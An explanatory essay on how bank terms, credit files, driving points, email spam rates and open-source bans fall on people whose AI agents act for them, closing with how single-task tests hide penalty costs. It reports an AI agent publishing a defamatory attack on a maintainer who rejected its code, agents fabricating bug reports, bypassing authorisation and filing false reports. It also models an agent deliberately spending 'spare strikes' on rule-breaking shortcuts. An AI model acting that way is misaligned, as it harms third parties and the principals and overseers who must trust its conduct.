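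The banks' new terms look most doubtful in cases of theft. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a thief made it with a login stolen in a data breach, or if a fraudster tricked the customer into revealing the login, because the CFPB doesn't count being tricked as giving the login away. But in November Citi changed its terms to make customers responsible for everything an agent does with the access they gave it, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). Wells Fargo also told customers that they are responsible for their agents' behaviour, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

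A contract can reduce a customer's liability under Regulation E, but the Act doesn't let customers waive its protections. Citi's clause may therefore be unenforceable if thieves steal a login from an agent's developer and use it themselves. The case is harder if hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to send the money. The customer agreed to let the agent have the login, and the fraudster deceived the agent rather than the customer, so the CFPB's answer about tricked customers doesn't clearly apply. By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' policies were unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

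None of this covers the late card payment in the household example. Regulation E deals with transfers that somebody made, and the agent failed to make one, so the bank has no transaction to refund.

Even when a bank owes a refund, paying it doesn't change the customer's credit file. Suppose a thief empties a checking account on 1 March and a credit card payment from it fails on 5 March. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it returns the money provisionally. A customer who complains at once should have the money by the middle of the month, well before the card bill is 30 days overdue. But somebody still has to send the card payment again. If an agent had recorded the bill as paid on 5 March, it wouldn't resend the payment, and the card issuer, which may be a different company from the bank, would report a late payment in April.

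### Correcting the file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors for free. The person tells the credit reporting company which entry is wrong and why, preferably with documents. The company must pass the dispute to the lender within five business days, and the lender must investigate and report back. The investigation must normally finish within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time. If the entry is inaccurate or incomplete, or the company can't verify it, the company must correct or delete it. The company must send the person the results within five business days of finishing the investigation. The Act also covers ChexSystems and Early Warning Services, so people can use the same procedure to dispute a wrongly reported bank account.

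If the dispute fails, the person can add a short statement to the file, complain to the CFPB or sue. People can also dispute an entry directly with the lender that reported it. Checking all three files makes sense, since a lender may have sent the same error to each credit bureau.

This procedure corrects inaccurate entries, but the record of the household's late payment is accurate. The bill was 35 days overdue, and the Act has no exception for a customer whose agent chose the delay. The four inquiries are probably accurate as well, because the household asked for bonuses and the agent applied in its name. The household can ask the card issuer to remove the late payment as a favour, but the issuer can refuse. A customer who paid late because a thief had emptied the checking account has a more sympathetic case, but the record is still accurate.

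An agent told to raise its principal's credit score might dispute every negative entry, true or not. Credit reporting companies may dismiss disputes they reasonably consider frivolous. Lenders may also ignore disputes sent to them directly by credit repair organisations, which charge to improve people's credit, and a company that sold such an agent might count as one. Filing many weak disputes could therefore make it harder for the principal to get a real error investigated.

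The agent would do better to look for errors early. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion let people see their credit files online for free every week, and doing so doesn't lower their scores. Read-only access to a bank account doesn't include these files, so an agent that manages the household's money has to ask for them separately.

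## Driving records: who gets the points when software drives

A household's late payment goes on the household's credit file, even if an agent chose to delay it. For a traffic violation, who gets the mark depends on whether anyone is in the driver's seat. If a car's software runs a red light while a person supervises, the police ticket that person. If the car has no driver, the police in California can now send a notice to the company responsible for the software.

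### California's licence points

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adds points to a driver's record for convictions involving unsafe driving. Speeding typically adds one point, more dangerous offences add two, and a missing licence-plate light adds none, according to the California DMV's *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)*. A collision the driver was responsible for can also add a point. Convictions in other states and Canada count too.

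The DMV compares the driver's total with thresholds for three periods:

| Action | Points in 12 months | Points in 24 months | Points in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Notice of intent to suspend | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| One year's probation, including a six-month suspension | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The suspension begins 34 days after California DMV mails the order. Any further point during the probation leads to another six-month suspension, and after a third violation of probation the driver loses the licence for a year. Under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 12810.5*, drivers can ask for a hearing, where the department must consider how much they drive. That might help someone who collected four points over 40,000 miles. But the point rules make no exception for violations that happened while software was driving under the driver's supervision.

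Most two-point violations stay on the public record for ten years and other traffic convictions for three, according to the California DMV's *Driver's Record Request*. The longest period in the table is 36 months, so a two-point violation remains visible for years after it stops counting towards a suspension.

Insurers use the same record and react sooner than the DMV. The California Department of Insurance's *Automobile Insurance* (2025) defines a "Good Driver" as someone who has held a licence for at least three years and has no more than one point. An insurer must charge Good Drivers at least 20% less than it would otherwise charge them. According to FindLaw, the statute counts points from the previous three years. Suppose a Good Driver pays $2,000 a year. A first one-point ticket leaves the discount in place. A second removes it, raising the premium to at least $2,500 until one of the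 two tickets is more than three years old. The second point therefore costs far more than the first, unlike on a credit file, where the first late payment tends to do the most damage.

In California, a judge may let a driver attend traffic school after a one-point ticket, which keeps the ticket from the driver's insurer. The DMV allows this only once in any 18 months, so a driver whose insurer sees a clean record may have already used this option and be unable to keep the next ticket from the insurer.

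### Tickets for the person supervising

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and chooses the car's speed. Tesla describes it as partial automation that needs a fully attentive driver at all times. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), draws the legal conclusion in its *ODI Resume* (2025): "The driver remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle". This responsibility includes obeying traffic laws.

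The driver chooses one of several driving profiles, and the software picks the speed. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which, according to the release notes, drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. On a 20-mile freeway commute, driving at 75 mph instead of 65 saves about two and a half minutes. The driver saves that time on every trip, while tickets are rare and may seem like bad luck.

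Suppose a driver on a fast profile gets a one-point speeding ticket about once a year, and that tickets arrive independently of one another. (The rate is invented, and the sums leave out traffic school.) The chance of four or more tickets in a given 12 months, enough for a suspension, is only about 2%. But over three years the driver expects three tickets, and the chance of getting at least two is

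1 − 4e⁻³ ≈ 0.80.

So this driver will probably keep the licence but lose the insurance discount. A slower profile that averages one ticket every three years lowers the chance of losing the discount in that time to 1 − 2e⁻¹, or about 26%. Someone who compared the two profiles over a week of commutes would probably get no tickets with either and prefer the faster one.

A person with three points from the past year is one ticket away from a suspension and should choose the slowest profile. Drivers can buy their own record online for $2, but the car presumably has no access to it, so the driver has to change the setting.

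### NHTSA's inquiry into FSD

NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by FSD on 7 October 2025. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the reports, the car had run a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. NHTSA wanted to know whether drivers had enough warning to prevent these violations. Any ticket still goes to the driver, who can't supervise a manoeuvre that begins without notice and is over in a second or two.

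By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for 33 details of each incident, such as the software version and the time between the first alert and the violation. It did not ask whether police had ticketed the driver, although it requested police reports, which might show this. Its examples of violations also omit speeding, probably the most common way to get a point. These omissions are reasonable because NHTSA is looking for safety defects, but they make its files a poor guide to how many points FSD has put on people's licences.

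NHTSA repeatedly gave Tesla more time to answer its questions. The original deadline was 19 January 2026. NHTSA extended it to 23 February for many of the questions, and then to 9 March for crash data such as video, as Electrek (2026) reported. On 4 March NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline again, to 13 April, for Tesla's account of its changes to the software. The inquiry was then still a preliminary evaluation. That month, NHTSA upgraded a separate preliminary evaluation of how FSD handles poor visibility to an engineering analysis after nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

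The April deadline came just over six months after the traffic inquiry opened. In that time, a driver could collect four points and lose their licence for behaviour that the regulator was still asking Tesla to explain.

When a driver prevents a violation, no official record contains it. In August 2026 the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted a video of a Tesla on FSD approaching a railway crossing where the warning lights were flashing. The car slowed but did not stop, and Xing braked to stay off the tracks. The case became public because Xing has an audience and *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reported it. Tesla could learn of such cases from the car's data, since software can log when a driver brakes suddenly. A speeding ticket is harder for the company to detect because it goes only to the driver.

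### Notices for cars without drivers

Until July 2026, a driverless car in California could break a traffic law without anyone receiving a ticket. State law tied traffic citations to "drivers", so police departments concluded that they had nobody to cite, according to the motoring site Wheelfront. The state legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 to change this, and the DMV adopted the detailed rules on 28 April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

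Since 1 July, a California officer who sees an apparent violation by a self-driving car can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of the technology. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The company must then report the incident to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 for a serious violation, Wheelfront reports. There is no fine. The DMV investigates, and if the company can't fix the problem, it may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's operating permit, according to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Restrictions can limit how many cars operate, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather, according to the law firm West Coast Trial Lawyers.

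Unlike a licence point, a notice doesn't require a conviction. That makes it weaker evidence of a fault, but the company hears about it within days, while the software version is still in use and the car's recordings are recent. A driver who contests a ticket may wait months to learn whether it will add a point.

The DMV has no table of thresholds for notices like the one for human drivers, so it has to use judgement. A simple count would work badly for a large fleet. Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in California, gives more than half a million rides a week across all its cities. If police issued one notice for every 100,000 rides, the company would receive about 260 a year. Four notices in 12 months might suggest that a person drives carelessly, but it would be an extraordinarily good record for a fleet of that size.

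### The November bar on Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California showed how far a sanction on a fleet can reach by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

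The sanction covered every Waymo car in the state, including those that had never been near the closure. This makes sense if they run the same software, because any of them might do the same thing at a similar closure. But when one person drives into a construction site, the state learns very little about other drivers.

Waymo's overall safety figures did not prevent the bar. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even if that figure is right, it measures crashes, and California was responding to cars that had driven past barriers and police. An agent can therefore lose permission to operate over a rare kind of fault, even when its average results are excellent.

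The ban slowed passengers' journeys but put nothing on their driving records. Waymo, which built the agent, is the principal here because it bears the mark and most of the loss.

### How marks reach the developer

If ten cars run by a company in Waymo's position misread the same junction, the company gets all ten notices and can correct the software for the whole fleet. If ten Tesla owners get tickets at that junction, each may think it was their own fault. The tickets go on ten licences, possibly in several states, and Tesla sees the pattern only if it collects the reports.

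Something close to this happened in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents in NHTSA's inquiry occurred at one intersection. The agency worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority to establish that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection, but it isn't clear whether the company had spotted the pattern before the authorities did.

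Tesla's reply to the December request suggests it had no ready count of traffic violations in its customers' reports. It searched its files for words people might use to describe a violation, got many irrelevant results, and had 8,313 records left to check by hand on 12 January. It could check about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla was asking for more time, so it had reason to stress how hard the work was. It may also have had good internal data on red lights that didn't come from complaints. But if Tesla had been paying its customers' tickets, it would surely have kept a list of them.

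If 100,000 customers each lost a $500 annual insurance discount because of a fast driving profile, they would together pay $50 million more a year, and the developer would pay none of it. The developer might even gain sales from people who want a system that drives fast.

The developer does face other pressures. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect. A driver who gets two tickets may cancel an FSD subscription or tell friends not to buy the car. Juries can award damages, and Accardi notes in *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* that the inquiry followed a $329 million verdict against Tesla. These pressures are strong when people die or are badly hurt, but much weaker for a one-point speeding ticket, which is too small to sue over and unlikely to prompt a recall. If a driver cancels a subscription over a ticket, the company may learn that the customer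 was unhappy without learning about the ticket.

The developer's information can be incomplete even for serious crashes. A June letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), which drew on a Reuters investigation, accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Tesla reportedly received no data from some fatal crashes.

Putting the record on the developer doesn't guarantee good driving either. Waymo had strong reasons to avoid the construction closure, but its cars still drove into it. Notices also depend on an officer seeing the violation, so a company could reduce them by having its cars drive more carefully only where police are likely to be watching.

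Tesla operates under both arrangements, because it also runs driverless taxis in Texas. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether these taxis speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the evidence consists of three social media videos and four incidents, with no crashes. NHTSA, which estimates that the fleet has about 1,000 cars, must decide by around 21 January 2027 whether to investigate. If a Tesla owner's car sped through an active school zone on FSD, a police officer could ticket the owner. If an investigation led Tesla to change how its taxis drive in school zones, owners would benefit only if the company made the same change to the software in their cars.

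## Reputation scores: email domains and open-source contributors

Everyone at a company shares the reputation of its email domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Gmail and other mailbox providers use that reputation to help decide whether a message goes to the inbox or the spam folder. If an AI agent sends sales emails that annoy people, invoices that an accountant sends from the same domain may end up in customers' spam folders.

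### How Gmail counts complaints

Gmail users can report a message as spam, and each report raises the sender's spam rate. Google calculates this rate daily and defines it in *Postmaster Tools dashboards* as the share of messages reaching engaged recipients' inboxes that those recipients mark as spam. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, senders should keep the rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, a rate above 0.1% hurts delivery, and a rate of 0.3% or more hurts it more. Google's *Email sender guidelines* apply the 0.3% limit to smaller senders too.

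Suppose an agent emails 1,000 Gmail users one Tuesday to offer them its principal's accounting software. Every message is polite and accurate and has an unsubscribe link, so a reviewer who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. All of them reach inboxes, and four recipients report spam. If the company sends nothing else to Gmail that day, its rate is

4 / 1,000 = 0.4%,

which is a third above the level Google tells senders never to reach. With two complaints the company would have stayed under 0.3%. To stay under 0.1% it would have needed none, since one complaint in 1,000 is exactly 0.1%.

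A small trial would probably have missed the problem. If each recipient has a 0.4% chance of complaining, the chance that 50 messages bring no complaints is 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%. The full campaign might also look fine to anyone who judged it by the number of replies.

If colleagues send another 3,000 messages that day and nobody complains about them, the complaint rate for the whole domain falls to 4 / 4,000, or 0.1%. An agent can offset complaints by sending mail that people want, whereas no number of good videos removes a YouTube strike. But the agent has still used up the domain's whole allowance of complaints for the day, and a few complaints about a colleague's newsletter would push the rate higher.

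The damage also spreads to colleagues' mail. Google warns that a high spam rate hurts the delivery of every type of message from the same sender. Invoices and password resets become more likely to land in spam, even though their recipients wanted them. The penalty applies to the company's domain, so it affects employees who may not know that the agent exists. Moving the campaign to a subdomain, such as offers.example.com, gives limited protection, because Google includes subdomains when it checks whether the main domain complies.

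The number of messages can have a more lasting effect than the complaints. If colleagues already send 4,000 receipts a day to Gmail users, the agent's 1,000 messages bring the total to 5,000, and Google may permanently classify the company as a bulk sender. The spam rate would be only 0.08%, so an agent that monitored only complaints would miss the problem. Bulk senders have to meet stricter rules, including one-click unsubscribing for marketing emails. If the company's spam rate later exceeds 0.3%, Google won't help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

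An agent that monitors the spam rate can also mistake a damaged reputation for a recovering one. Once Gmail sends most of a company's messages straight to spam, few people see them in their inboxes and can report them, so the rate may drop to zero. If the agent responded by sending another 1,000 messages, it would damage the domain's reputation further, because messages that Gmail itself flags as spam also count against it. The reputation rating, which Google shows separately on a scale from Bad to High, is a better guide. Small companies may see neither figure, since Google leaves out some data on days when a sender's volume is low.

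### curl's bug bounty

In open-source software, anyone can read the code and propose changes, and the maintainers who run a project decide what to accept. They keep track of contributors' reputations themselves, by remembering who has wasted their time. AI tools have made it easy for strangers to send plausible but worthless work, which many maintainers call slop.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that he estimates is running in up to 30 billion places. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. About one report in six used to describe a real flaw. Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30 after people began sending AI-written reports (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). One report described a flaw in a function that did not exist and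 included faked output from a debugging tool.

Stenberg tried several ways to hold the senders responsible. He asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On curl's mailing list (2025), one participant suggested considering reports only from people with a positive reputation on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports. In each case, the damage was to the name on the sender's account, which meant little to anyone who could easily replace it.

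At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them to GitHub, a site where developers share code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), partly because GitHub didn't let the team publish invalid reports. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments. Stenberg wanted a system that could block abusive users and limit how often people submit reports. He suspected that curl would increasingly need to consider how people submitting reports had behaved in other projects.

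Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem by April. About 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI, although reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Ending the payments probably did not cause this improvement. In early February, Stenberg had said the payments might not make much difference, and maintainers of more than 25 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation. If so, the reports improved without any sender, human or AI, having to learn from a ban.

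The accurate reports created a different burden, with about ten a day arriving in October, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). Stenberg rejected suggestions that he ignore anything made with AI. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were typically correct and that ignoring real flaws would leave users vulnerable. Instead, from 26 October curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders could help. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

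That month curl also lowered its limit on open pull requests, or proposed code changes, to two per contributor. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. The team doesn't have to judge anyone's record, but careful contributors have to wait too. If an agent opens two weak pull requests from its principal's account, the principal can't open another until the team deals with one of those two.

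### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch in February 2026, a system that makes a new account much less useful for escaping a ban. People can't contribute to a project until an existing contributor vouches for them (Willison, 2026). Contributors can also denounce someone, which blocks that person. The project keeps these decisions in a simple text file, according to SourceForge.

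A new GitHub account can't contribute to a project that uses Vouch until someone approves it, whereas a new YouTube channel can upload videos because it has no strikes. Someone who abandons a denounced account therefore has to persuade a contributor to approve the new one. The project denounces the account that made the contribution, so if an agent works through its principal's account, the project denounces the principal's username.

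### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. The account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) reports that it replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Gizmodo gives the post's title as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

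The agent's post damaged Shambaugh's own reputation. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations to him, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. In an earlier post, which jmason.ie (2026) quoted, Shambaugh had contrasted a person who searched for his name, and might ask him about the attack, with another agent that searched for his name. An agent screening job applicants could count the attack against him, although no institution had issued it and he would have nowhere to appeal.

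The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and that the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their part, so this account is weak evidence that the agent acted alone. Whoever chose to attack Shambaugh, the agent's accounts used the invented name MJ Rathbun, so the attack did not damage the reputation attached to the operator's own name.

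### Sanctions that the agent does not remember

An agent that forgets each task when it ends also forgets any sanction, unless its software saves a note and the next session reads it. OpenClaw agents can edit a file that describes their personality, so some lessons could last. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several AI models, so the model that received one rejection might not be the one that made the next proposal.

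*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) addresses this problem with rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. Johnson argues that because an agent may not know it has been penalized, the system has to restrict what it can do instead of relying on it to change. Penalties start with warnings and escalate to limits on how often the agent can act, then suspension, then a ban. Agents and their operators can look up their current standing, and the system notifies the operator at the higher penalty levels. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning goes into quarantine for a limited time before the ordinary penalties apply.

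A suspended agent can't post, whether or not it remembers why it was suspended. If it was using the account of the person it acts for, the suspension locks that person out too. That person can remember the suspension, and may then change the agent's instructions or stop using it. A sanction can therefore improve the agent's later behaviour, provided that the person sees the notice and understands the fault.

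Johnson tested parts of the scheme in a simulation with 100 agents. The scheme's precision, the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance, was 0.826 under moderate adversity, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. Under greater stress, it was 0.807, compared with 0.740. The simulation did not use the growing penalties, so these results are not evidence that the penalties work.

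Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested penalties that accumulate in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. In three simulated settings, language model agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half the agents in each run were bad actors. Some had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and others were prompted to win at all costs. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and any agent the system removed earned nothing more.

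Each run lasted 15 rounds, but the agents could see only their latest five. By round 10, an agent could no longer see a false report it had made in round 4.

In the simplest version, any report got the accused agent removed, so bad agents used false reports to get rid of competitors. When the bad agents were the specially trained ones, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones on social media and among the chatbots. An agent that follows every rule can therefore still get its principal into trouble if a competitor's agent reports it. A wrongful ban of this kind would be deliberate, unlike the accidental ones at Google.

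The most reliable version, EscRepVote, gives each agent a score for the accuracy of its reports:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of valid reports it has made, f is the number of false ones, and k sets the severity of the penalty. Everyone starts at 2/3. With k at 3, a value the paper uses as an illustration, one false report lowers the score to 1/3, two lower it to 1/6, and three lower it to 2/21, or about 0.10. When agents report someone, the system adds up their scores and investigates once the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger an investigation with a single report. It would take seven reports from agents that had each made three false ones.

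Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each version removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A result of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The table gives averages over eight runs with the specially trained bad agents.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove anyone who makes a false report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
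| Reliability score with constant penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with growing penalties (EscRepVote) | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters immediately did worse than chance among the chatbots, because it punished good agents for honest mistakes. But it worked best when prompts explicitly told the bad chatbots to abuse the reporting system, scoring 6.83 against 1.83 for EscRepVote. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, so it is a sensible choice for platform operators who don't know what kind of abuse to expect.

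The growing penalties reduced an agent's influence over investigations. The results measure which agents the system removed, so they don't show that any agent became more honest after a penalty. The simulation also kept the same group of agents throughout each run. On a real platform, an agent whose score had fallen to 0.10 could return to 2/3 by opening a new account, just as the people Stenberg banned could open new ones.

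### Shared lists and newcomers

Sharing reputations between projects would make it harder to start again with a clean record, but it could also spread mistakes. In *Show HN*, a developer who posts as rosslazer describes an index that finds Vouch files across GitHub and calculates a score for each user, giving more weight to approval from popular projects. The developer planned to let other projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. If a popular project vouched for a careless agent's account, others might admit it without checking its work. A mistaken denunciation could also spread if the index counts it against the user.

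Hashimoto responded to concerns about who should judge contributors by saying that each project decides for itself. "I'm not the value police for the world," he wrote. This keeps one project's mistakes from spreading to others as long as maintainers make their own decisions, but automatic approval based on a shared score would weaken that protection.

Newcomers are a harder problem, because restrictions on new accounts also affect honest beginners. Stenberg conceded at the conference that every way of limiting bad reports makes it harder for everyone to submit reports. A minimum reputation could keep out someone whose first report concerns a critical flaw. Johnson's rules let newcomers contribute, but their work goes into a separate queue for closer review, and they can't review other agents' work until they have built up a record. The closer review means more work for reviewers.

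Shambaugh's account of the matplotlib case supports a different reply, that keeping agents out can protect newcomers. He had reserved the speed improvement for beginners, and spent longer describing and testing it than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept, but a beginner could still have learned from their comments, and an agent that took the task would have removed that opportunity.

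Experienced contributors risk more by letting an agent use their accounts. If a project denounces a beginner's new account, the beginner loses little by abandoning it. Someone with ten years of accepted work under the same name would have to give up that history to escape the denunciation.

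## Why training and tests that reset after each task miss the cost

A test that gives the agent a fresh account for every task can't show how much a penalty would harm a principal with a long history.

### A three-strike account

Suppose each task an agent completes is worth 10 to its principal. A shortcut, such as posting without checking the platform's rules, adds 1 but brings a 2% chance of a mark. Marks never expire, and the third closes the account for good. The discount factor is 0.99, so each task counts for 1% less than the one before.

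Let m be the number of marks left before closure, so that a clean account has m = 3 and a closed one has m = 0. Let V(m) be the most the principal can expect from that point on. Then V(0) = 0, and for an open account V(m) is the larger of

10 + 0.99V(m)

for careful work and

11 + 0.99[0.98V(m) + 0.02V(m − 1)]

for the shortcut.

An agent that is always careful never gets a mark, so it earns 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 from any open account. With one mark left, an agent that kept taking the shortcut would earn only 11 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 369, so care is best and V(1) = 1,000. With two marks left, another mark still leaves an account worth 1,000, so the shortcut is better. Solving the second expression gives V(2) = (11 + 0.0198 × 1,000) / 0.0298, or about 1,034. The same calculation gives about 1,056 for a clean account.

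| Marks left | Value of the account | Cost of the next mark | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,056 | 22 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 1,034 | 34 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Careful work |

The shortcut is worth taking when the loss from the next mark is less than 1 / (0.99 × 0.02), or about 50. An agent that always takes it earns about 777 from a clean account and loses the account after 150 tasks on average.

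A test of single tasks ranks these agents in the wrong order. The agent that takes the shortcut scores 11 and the careful agent scores 10, although in real use they would earn 777 and 1,000. In a test of 20 separate tasks, the shortcut has about a two in three chance (0.98²⁰) of bringing no mark at all.

The best policy deliberately uses its two spare strikes, so it has learned to weigh each mark against the gain from the shortcut rather than to avoid marks altogether. It would use them even if the shortcut were certain to bring a mark, because 11 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,001, slightly more than it would get by always being careful. A careful agent in this example never gets a mark, so it has no other use for the strikes. In practice, it might need them, since institutions also issue marks by mistake. If careful work brought a mark once in a thousand tasks, the best policy would use one spare strike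 and keep the other in case that happened.

The 1,056 figure includes only what the principal gains. Unlike a strike for a missed restaurant booking, a speeding ticket also reflects a danger to other people, so a principal may want the agent to obey the speed limit even with a clean licence.

### What hides the loss

Six different problems can hide this loss, and longer episodes solve only some of them.

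The most obvious reason is that the reset wipes the record. If an account is lost after three strikes, but each task starts with a clean record and can add at most one strike, an agent can practise on a million tasks without ever losing the account. A longer episode solves this if the record lasts for the whole episode.

Even with a lasting record, a run may be too short for careful work to score better. Without discounting, an agent that always takes the shortcut outscores a careful one on average unless the run has at least 93 tasks. A run that long corrects the ranking but leaves a small distortion at the end. If the account resets after the last task, an agent with one mark left gets its best score by taking the shortcut in each of the final five tasks, because too few tasks remain for closure to matter.

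The reward may also leave out the loss. *TAPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that rewards for agents typically indicate only success or failure at the end of an episode. In the three-strike account, closure at least stops the agent from earning more, so a long enough run would include the loss. But if a driving system's reward measures only journey time, it will never include the owner's insurance premium, however many journeys the run covers.

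*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes the same gap in tests. An agent that bypasses authorisation or invents a confirmation can get the same score as one that follows every required step. The paper proposes rejecting any success that an agent reached through a serious violation. This rule suits violations that are never acceptable, but it would also forbid using up a strike that the person can spare.

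A fixed penalty for each mark doesn't work either, because the right penalty depends on how many marks the principal already has. In training on separate tasks, a penalty below 50 leaves the shortcut attractive even on the last strike. A penalty above 50 stops the agent from ever taking it, which gives up the extra 56 that a clean account can earn.

Marks are also rare. It takes 149 shortcuts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Longer runs and more runs both help. Some tests already repeat each task, including τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated retail and airline customers. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, report that agents on τ-bench succeed consistently much less often than they succeed once. Repeating tasks can show that an agent breaks a rule 2% of the time, but not what happens after a third violation, because every attempt starts with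 a clean account.

Because an account closes only when its marks reach a threshold, an agent that gets one or two marks and sees nothing happen has some reason to conclude that marks are harmless. A longer run corrects this only if it lasts until the account closes, and in a run of 20 tasks the shortcut closes a clean account less than 1% of the time. Starting some runs with two marks already on the account solves this with fewer tasks. The careful agent then comes out ahead in any run of at least 11 tasks, compared with at least 93 when the account starts clean.

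Finally, the agent may be unable to see the record, and longer episodes don't fix that. An agent that doesn't know its count and decides at random whether to take the shortcut does best by taking it in about one task in eleven. This earns only about 5 more than always taking care, while an agent that knows its count earns 56 more. The obvious remedy is to give the agent the count, and one of the training methods described later starts by doing this.

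### Longer runs in current tests

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more unsafe behaviour appears when a test runs longer. In each scenario, a simulated user pressed an agent to cross a boundary, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection was still pending. The researchers ran 180 scenarios across five models, first with a limit of four turns and then ten. A language model judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely.

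| Type of scenario | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| All 180 scenarios | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Long-Horizon Instability (35) | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective Drift (35) | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| All other types (110) | 30.9% | 35.5% |

The largest rise came in Long-Horizon Instability, where small errors build up over several steps. The extra turns made no overall difference in Objective Drift, where the agent gradually replaces its original goal. The rise across all scenarios is modest, and part of it may have come from the simulated user having more chances to apply pressure. In a separate check of four-turn runs, human labels matched the judge's verdicts only 78% of the time.

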